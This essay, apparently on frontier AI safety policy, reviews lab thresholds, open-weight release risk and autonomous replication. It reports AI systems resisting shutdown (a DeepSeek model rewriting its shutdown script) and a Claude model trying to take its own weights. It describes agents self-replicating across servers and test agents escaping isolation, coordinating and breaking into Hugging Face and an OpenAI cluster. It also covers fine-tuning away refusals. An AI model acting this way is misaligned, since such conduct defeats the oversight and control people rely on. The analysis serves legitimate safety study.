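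One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a document on the model's safety, which reported that the model had saturated most of the automated evaluations for this threshold. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equal to 40 hours of an expert's work.

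Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. The staff used the model every day and knew what the job required, so their views are useful evidence. But they worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and the sample was small. If 17 percent of all staff had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about one time in twenty.

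Anthropic acknowledged on 10 February that ruling out the threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although it had concluded that its policy did not require one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* later concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

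Two weeks after that judgement, Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one: compressing two years of progress into one. At the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Now it only recommends that the industry do something similar.

The new threshold was hard to measure too. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases in which AI tools greatly speed up progress but the overall pace stays constant or slows. If AI doubled the speed of research while chip shortages halved it, for example, the pace would not change and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, which is reasonable, but the same contribution from AI could now count for less. The commentator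 Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that the company several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that by August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research were saturated as well. Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the unredacted report's figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

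Outsiders can't settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be true, but it means the public has to trust Anthropic and METR, which are both unsure themselves.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it only expects. Acting early is sensible when the evidence always arrives late, but meeting the threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. It plans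 to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, search them for suspicious behaviour, and do ambitious research on security and alignment.

### Safeguards switched on early

Companies have also responded to uncertainty by being stricter, whereas NASA's managers treated doubt about the O-rings as permission to launch. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology that July without definitive evidence. Google added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as a precaution.

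In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security holes, although the company's policy did not require this restriction. By August, according to Webull's news feed, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons.

A safeguard can fail after a company switches it on. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for weapons-related content, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A company that promises to maintain its safeguards may not find out quickly when it has broken that promise.

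Most of the precautions were also affordable. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to implement level 3 "at reasonable costs". But eight days before switching the safeguards on, it had changed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its security had to stop. It argued that misuse by many outside users was the main danger, and that theft by a few employees would add little. The argument is plausible, but the timing is what one would expect if the company had found part of the standard hard to meet.

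### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic faced a different kind of pressure from the US Defense Department. Its models were already running on the department's classified networks, but its contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, he gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree.

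Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, or to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. His department said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. It argued that the law already restricted both, and that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide what the military may lawfully do. The argument has considerable merit, because a general can't plan an operation around software whose maker might object halfway through.

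Amodei refused. He said AI was not yet reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that it contained the same prohibitions, but OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes and was relying on existing law and its own technical controls. After an outcry, OpenAI added a sentence saying its system would not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance of Americans. An agency that collects Americans' data while looking for foreigners could claim that it did not intend to surveil Americans.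 The American lawyers who narrowed the definition of torture had also relied on intention.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

Anthropic kept these two limits on use, despite considerable consequences for the company, in the same week that it dropped its pledge to pause. The limits were easier to keep than the pledge because they didn't depend on a test score, and breaking them would have required Amodei to sign something on a particular day while his employees and the public watched. His objection to autonomous weapons will weaken as the systems improve, though, because it rests on their unreliability.

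The dispute also complicates the argument that acting alone is pointless. A competitor replaced Anthropic almost immediately and the Pentagon still got its AI, which fits that argument. But Anthropic evidently thought the refusal was worth making, and the public reaction forced OpenAI to tighten its terms.

### Learning or normalization?

Barkett and colleagues' test is based on what prompted each revision and whether it loosened the rules. The table below applies the test to the main changes, though some entries are debatable.

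| Date | Change | Direction | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests less often and widens its exception for competitors; adds a threshold for AI research | Mostly looser | A year's experience with the tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause on competitors and stops tracking persuasion | Mostly looser | Faster model development; possible releases by rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its level 3 security, then switches level 3 on | Looser, then stricter | Tests that could not rule out help with weapons |
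| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause; adds Risk Reports and a roadmap | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure | Ambiguous tests; expected conduct of rivals |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains the power to approve outside reviewers | Stricter | No specific event given |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for AI research | Looser | Internal debate about what to measure |
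| November 2026 | Anthropic declares that threshold met, then delays a model | Stricter | Forecasts of its own progress |

The dates of these changes don't by themselves show normalization. The companies did not tie any of the changes to a particular rival's release, and several followed real discoveries about what tests can measure. The stated reasons are less reassuring, because the two changes that most weakened a duty to hold back, OpenAI's clause on competitors and Anthropic's dropped pledge, are both based on what rivals might do. Anthropic would reply that its rivals' behaviour is safety information, since it affects the total risk. That is fair in principle, but it is much easier for a company to err in its own favour when forecasting what competitors will do than when interpreting a test result.

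The cost of safety measures explains the pattern better than either learning or normalization. The companies have mostly tightened their rules where that required classifiers, reports and reviewers, and loosened them where the rules would have required stopping work or defending against a foreign state. A company that was sincerely learning might do the same, because it often makes sense to take cheap measures first. But a record of taking cheap measures is a poor reason to expect a company to hold back when doing so is expensive.

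The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is the best evidence against that reading. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident had forced it to. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded that the company would not slow down on its own. The delay is short, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a general pause. The delay may also not have cost Anthropic much, since its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it while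 a competitor releases a stronger model would be much better evidence of restraint than anything in the policy's nine versions.

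## Open release of dangerous model weights

A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, whereas it can revise a safety policy again or later widen or narrow access to a restricted model. Anyone with enough computing power can go on running, copying and changing a published model without telling the developer.

Under the proposed red line, nobody should publish the weights of a model that would substantially help people cause mass harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Most published models are far from this line. People disagree about which models count as dangerous, and developers now publish models far more capable than one OpenAI hesitated to release in 2019.

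### Why safeguards come off

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can screen requests, ban users and repair a safeguard that someone has beaten. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, a developer that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

The only safeguards left after release are those inside the model, mainly its training to refuse harmful requests. This training affects when the model helps but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can train it a little further on examples in which it complies, and it will largely stop refusing. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Sometimes asking again is enough, as AISI's testers found when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, refused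 some of their hacking tasks.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model something new rather than remove its refusals. But an attacker who has the missing material can still train the model on it or paste it into a prompt.

A leak has the same effect as a release. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them online, and Meta's takedown requests couldn't remove every copy.

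At first, hardware limits who can use the largest models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that running the most capable ones at full capacity can take equipment worth millions of dollars. That protection is temporary, because models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, according to a 2025 finding in *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI.

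### The case for publishing

Hospitals, banks and governments can run an open model without sending their data to anyone. They can adapt it to their own work, and the developer can't change or withdraw it. Scientists need the weights for some kinds of safety research, including some of AISI's own.

Open models also compete with closed ones. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model didn't get as far. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute think tank, reports that open models now process most of the text that AI products handle.

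The argument for not depending on a few firms became much stronger on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality. A business running an open model on its own computers could not have lost access this way.

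Most of these benefits don't require the newest model to be open. A hospital that wants to keep its records private can often use a model a year behind the newest. Defence against hackers is the exception, because a defender may need a model as good as the attacker's. The Chinese company Moonshot AI argues that open weights let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A company could instead give defenders special access to a closed model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but it would probably choose large organizations and leave out volunteers who maintain obscure programs.

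### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied how convincing the text was. That August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own replica. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

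No disaster followed the full release of GPT-2. OpenAI's caution was reasonable when nobody knew what such models would do, but it had set the limit too low. Raising it was a justified revision rather than erosion, because OpenAI had spent nine months collecting evidence about the danger itself. People have cited GPT-2 to dismiss later warnings, but that argument is much weaker, because the harmlessness of a model that struggled to keep a story consistent for a page is little evidence about one that can break into a company's network.

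OpenAI kept the weights of its next models private, while Meta published increasingly capable ones. In July 2024, a week after Meta released its largest model yet, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported to President Biden on open weights. It advised the government not to restrict them for now, but to monitor the risks and be ready to act. It said the evidence did not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

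In 2019 OpenAI asked whether GPT-2 could do harm. The NTIA later judged open models by their marginal risk, that is, whether they could do more harm than closed models and other existing technologies.

OpenAI considered both questions in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, as an attacker might. Even then, the model stayed below the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also compared it with open models from Chinese developers and concluded that releasing it would add little to the biological capabilities already available.

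Releasing a model because it doesn't reach High is very different from releasing it because it adds little to what competitors have already released. Competitors' releases don't change whether a model reaches High, but each one makes it easier to say that the next model adds little.

### How marginal risk ratchets

Marginal risk is a sensible standard for a single decision. Withholding a model prevents harm only if people can't get the same help elsewhere, and it always gives up the benefits of release. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues criticized much of the research on open models' dangers for not comparing the models with what was already available. Showing that a model can explain how a pathogen spreads is little evidence of added risk if a search engine finds the same explanation.

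Risk can accumulate when developers apply the standard repeatedly. Suppose two developers take turns publishing models, and both follow a rule that a release is acceptable if it adds less than 10 percent to the risk from models people can already download. If each release adds 5 percent to the existing risk, every release passes, and after 20 releases the risk is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7 times its starting level. If the developers had compared the risk after each release with the starting level instead, they would have stopped at the second release, because 1.05² is 1.1025, an increase of just over 10 percent.

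In the earlier toy model of a moving baseline, the alarm failed because people got used to more risk. Here it can fail even if nobody becomes complacent, because the rival's last model is already available and each developer can honestly report that its own adds little risk.

The rule leaves out how a release affects later decisions. Publishing a model raises the baseline for the next developer, so a full estimate would include the chance that this leads to a more dangerous release, multiplied by the extra harm. A developer may be right that its rival will publish anyway, but if both reason this way, neither counts the harm.

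Test scores from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, show what such a series of steps can look like. CVE-Bench measures how well a model exploits known security holes.

| Open model | Released | CVE-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 36.0 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 50.5 |

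None of these models scored more than ten points above the one before, but the score nearly doubled in ten months. The table doesn't prove that marginal-risk reasoning caused the rise, because the whole industry was improving and not every developer used that reasoning. On another hacking test, Kimi K2 Thinking did worse than gpt-oss.

CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had. Developers who compare their models only with what is available would count a rarely used model as much as a popular one. They would then overestimate the existing danger and underestimate how much the next model adds to it.

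Open releases also weaken the case for restricting closed models. Uren (2026) argued in a June Lawfare newsletter that progress in open models had made the debate over Mythos moot. OpenAI's clause on competitors allows a similar argument. Closed releases may also make open models more capable. According to The Decoder, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Fable's release helped improve open models even though Anthropic never published its weights.

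### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend on what the researchers measure.

| Who measured it | Open models compared | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best open models | General | About 3 |
| AISI | Models released January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | About 4 |
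| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The Chinese company Z.ai makes the GLM models. The figures show no clear trend because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, but open models are less than a year behind in all of them.

A gap of a few months can still be large in practice. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks. The best closed models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a small corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from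 trying.

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to repair their systems, but it doesn't stop attackers from getting the ability. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so if open models stay six or seven months behind, someone could publish an equally capable one in March or April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned that it could not tell from its measurements whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

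### Evidence of misuse

The clearest documented harm comes from open image generators, which people have used to make sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found almost 3,000 illegal AI-generated images that users had posted on one dark-web forum in a month.

Evidence about hacking is harder to interpret. A few weeks after OpenAI published gpt-oss, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used the smaller gpt-oss model to write its attack code. The ransomware turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University, which showed that such an attack could work but not that criminals were using one.

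In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a more worrying experiment, in which GLM-5.3 turned the code for Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish this code before most users receive the update, so someone could use such an attack against anyone who had not yet updated.

Criminals and spies also misuse closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organizations. Anthropic could discover this because the hackers were using its servers. Nobody keeps comparable records for a model running on a criminal's own computer, so the small number of confirmed attacks with open models is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

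### New limits in China

Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open models, and several have begun to limit what they release. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that sorts each model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the tiers as follows.

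| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed ones | An analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without outside safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

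Testing models without external safeguards matters because people who download the weights don't get DeepSeek's filters. In an evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of tests with the filters on and 40 percent with them off.

The tiers are defined relative to other models, so a model can move to a lower tier without changing. A model that matches the best closed systems at hacking is in L3 today. It moves to L2 once a closed developer releases something better, and to L1 once anyone publishes a stronger open model. Some relaxation makes sense if defenders have used the intervening months to fix vulnerabilities, but the model's tier would fall even if nobody had fixed anything.

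The margin required in L3 is an absolute test because the red lines don't depend on what competitors have released. DeepSeek takes the red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also says it will record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. Marginal-risk comparisons leave out the cumulative contribution.

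But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, does not promise to publish its analysis of the margin, and draws its ethics committee from its own staff, including the product team. The policy's status is also uncertain, because 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. The same report mentions plans by Alibaba and Tencent to reduce their advanced models' hacking abilities.

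Moonshot tried to limit the ability itself by removing data related to hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model in October and said it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This shows that a developer can give up some dangerous ability and still have a product. But the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so the precautions slowed the growth in hacking ability but did not stop it.

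Moonshot said that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this test is relative, because the most capable model defines the frontier. Moonshot could meet it indefinitely while publishing increasingly dangerous models, as long as another developer's model was always slightly more capable.

| Test | Relative or absolute | Effect of a stronger model from a competitor |
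|---|---|---|
| NTIA's marginal risk, 2024 | Relative | Makes release easier to justify |
| gpt-oss: stays below High | Absolute | None |
| gpt-oss: adds little to existing open models | Relative | Makes release easier to justify |
| Moonshot's pledge on hacking | Relative | Makes release easier to justify |
| DeepSeek's tiers | Relative | May put the same model in a lower tier |
| DeepSeek's margin below red lines | Absolute | None, if the red lines stay where they are |

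### What the two governments want

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness". Webster points out that Xi also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable, and he disagrees with observers who took the call as a commitment to open weights whatever the risk. He thinks the Chinese government wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently did not find Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 too dangerous to publish.

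China also has strong reasons to allow publication. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract talent to Chinese start-ups and undercut expensive American services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the government already monitors the Chinese internet so closely. A cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. In October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find security holes. The ban would apply even if foreigners could already get the technology elsewhere. The proposal's effect on open weights will depend on whether officials count a general-purpose model as such a tool.

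American policy has been inconsistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted all published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release could have freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May and in July encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly to compete with China. In June 2026 it imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic. The administration therefore applied its strictest control to models that Anthropic could monitor and switch off. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

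### How well the line could hold

A ban on publishing dangerous weights meets some of the conditions for a lasting prohibition unusually well. Publication is easy to detect, and the developer is easy to identify because it normally puts its name on the model, although a thief or an anonymous leaker would be harder to identify. A government can also prohibit companies in its territory from publishing weights, but it would need other governments to do the same.

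This red line is weakest at the word "dangerous", because a model's danger is a matter of degree, like the severity of pain in the definition of torture. A ban on publishing any weights would remove the ambiguity, but hardly anyone would accept it, because it would give up all the benefits of releasing harmless models to stop a few harmful ones.

Developers can also expect to gain a lot from crossing the line. Publishing a strong model brings a small company users, investors and recruits, and may please its government. The people who would defend the line are scattered, while thousands of businesses and researchers rely on open models and would notice at once if the supply stopped. Punishing a developer after the release can't undo the damage, though it could still deter the next one.

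Developers can use licences to restrict how open weights are used, but these restrictions don't depend on how dangerous the model is. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters under a restrictive licence. A licence can stop law-abiding companies from competing with the developer, but criminals will ignore it.

An absolute test with a fixed baseline would best resist gradual erosion. For example, developers could agree not to publish any model that gives a novice substantially more help in making a biological weapon than the tools of 2023 did. They would have to name the tests in advance and let outsiders run them on a version of the model without safeguards. They would also have to keep the 2023 baseline after a competitor had published a more dangerous model, when the limit would look most pointless.

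For models with dangerous hacking abilities, a compulsory delay might be easier to maintain than a ban on release. A developer could publish a model only after defenders had used an equally capable closed one for, say, a year. Outsiders could check a release date more easily than they could judge how dangerous a model is, and companies would only have to postpone a release, not give it up. A delay would do much less against biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed in a year the way software flaws can.

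## Autonomous replication

An AI system that copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human permission is hard to switch off, because someone has to find every copy. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 put autonomous replication first on their list of red lines. Models have since become much better at the tasks it requires, yet Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat replication as a threshold that triggers safeguards.

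### What replication requires

To replicate in the outside world, a system has to rent or break into a computer with suitable chips, obtain its own weights and move them there. It then has to install the right software, start the model and connect it to the program that lets it act. The copy has to survive restarts and attempts to remove it. The system also has to earn money to pay for any computing power it doesn't steal.

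A system can be fairly good at each part of autonomous replication and still rarely complete all of them. If it succeeds at each of the five parts 60 percent of the time, and the results are independent, it succeeds at all five only about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). These numbers are invented, and the true figure for all five would probably be higher because a model that is good at one part tends to be good at others. A system that always fails at even one part cannot replicate autonomously.

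### The Fudan study and RepliBench

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had replicated themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024) describes how they connected two open models to a program that let the models type commands on a computer, then told each system to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". The system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five. Neither system refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model because it had identified a possible conflict with the copy.

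The researchers also reported that a system had copied itself to avoid being shut down, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had added code that ordered the system to replicate when it received a shutdown signal. A follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

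RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the component skills of autonomous replication separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and staying there. Some tasks involve passing a bank's identity checks or buying time on a cloud service. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these evaluations, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled with the later stages. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection.

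Some RepliBench scores can make a model seem more reliable than it is. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task groups when one success in ten attempts was enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which exceeds 50 percent when *p* is about 7 percent. A model could therefore get that score while failing more than nine attempts in ten.

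### Whether the Fudan systems crossed the line

Pan and colleagues defined replication as making a separate, running copy with the same functions as the original, without human help. Their systems met that definition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used a broader one. They had tested their models on a range of separate tasks and concluded that the models could do few of the important ones. METR's definition of autonomous replication also requires a system to obtain money and computing power for itself. The Fudan systems didn't have to, because the researchers gave them a computer with the weights already on it.

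Critics added that copying files and starting a program is a routine programming task, and that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. Pan and colleagues stress that their systems had to plan the work and solve problems without instructions, and that each copy could in principle copy itself again. Those are real differences from a virus, but anyone could still have stopped the Fudan copies by switching off one machine.

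The wording agreed in Beijing supports the Fudan researchers more than their critics acknowledged, because it says that no AI system should be "able to" copy itself without human approval and assistance. The researchers approved the copying by ordering it, but the systems needed no assistance and could presumably have copied themselves without approval. On a literal reading, AI systems had crossed the red line by the end of 2024.

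Read literally, the red line sits at the easiest part of replication, long before the danger that justified it. People argued about what counted as crossing it, and nobody had to stop anything. If systems can cross a line without causing harm, the next warning also becomes easier to dismiss, just as GPT-2 made warnings about publishing model weights easier to dismiss.

### Break in, copy, repeat

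In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research filled in one of the missing parts. They gave each AI agent a single instruction to break into another computer, install a complete working copy of a model there and check that it answered requests. The target had one deliberately planted weakness and no defences. The table shows how far the agents got, excluding attempts in which they refused.

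| Model | Attempts | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Claude Opus 4.5 broke in every time but produced a working copy in only one attempt in six. Three months later, its successor did so in four attempts in five. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they couldn't reach their own, which sit on company servers, so only the Qwen models replicated in the strict sense of copying themselves.

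The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. They then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that they told the agent where its target was, and that real servers have better defences and rarely keep their passwords where the test servers did. The target also needed expensive chips, which few computers on the internet have. They think finding suitable machines would be the main obstacle in practice.

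A population of copies grows only if the average copy makes more than one new copy before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy needs to attack at least four suitable targets on average. At 6 percent, the rate for Qwen3.5-122B on its third successive jump, each needs to attack 17. Time may not be a major constraint, because each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and the median organization takes ten days to notice an intruder, according to Mandiant, a security company quoted by Air and colleagues. But at the 6 percent rate, copies that can't find 17 suitable targets each will probably die out. The success rates are from May and may understate what the best systems can do now, because OpenAI has since rated Astra's hacking ability Critical.

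By the end of its 2025 testing, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate without instructions. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 percent. Even if models don't try to replicate on their own, criminals can instruct them to.

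A model can reproduce without copying its weights. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can reproduce by training their offspring, and that they evolve when selection favours some offspring over others. Large models can write such small replicators. It is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by training its own offspring, but if that became feasible, a red line that mentions only copying would not cover it.

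### From threshold to research topic

Under Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, a model's ability to replicate autonomously would trigger level 3 safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation but not automatically require those safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped replication from the level 3 thresholds.

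OpenAI's 2023 framework listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks. In April 2025 the company moved replication to a new group of research categories, which don't affect whether it can release a model. It said these abilities could cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which include plausible and measurable danger.

There is a reasonable case for both changes. A copy is dangerous mostly because of what it can do, such as hacking or AI research, and does no harm merely by existing. Both companies kept thresholds for AI research, and OpenAI kept one for hacking. A model that could spread through well-defended networks would very likely reach the hacking threshold.

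The limit disappeared while models' ability to replicate was growing. OpenAI demoted replication a month after the second Fudan paper, while success rates in the British institute's tests were climbing from 5 to 60 percent. Anthropic first made the trigger a checkpoint and then removed it, and neither change looked like abandoning a red line. Both companies published their new policies, but each change drew far less attention than Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. Even if the danger was too hard to measure in 2025, OpenAI now has better measurements and could reconsider.

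### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several released and unreleased models could exploit security flaws, with weaker safeguards than its customers get. It intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attacking agents took full control of one of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

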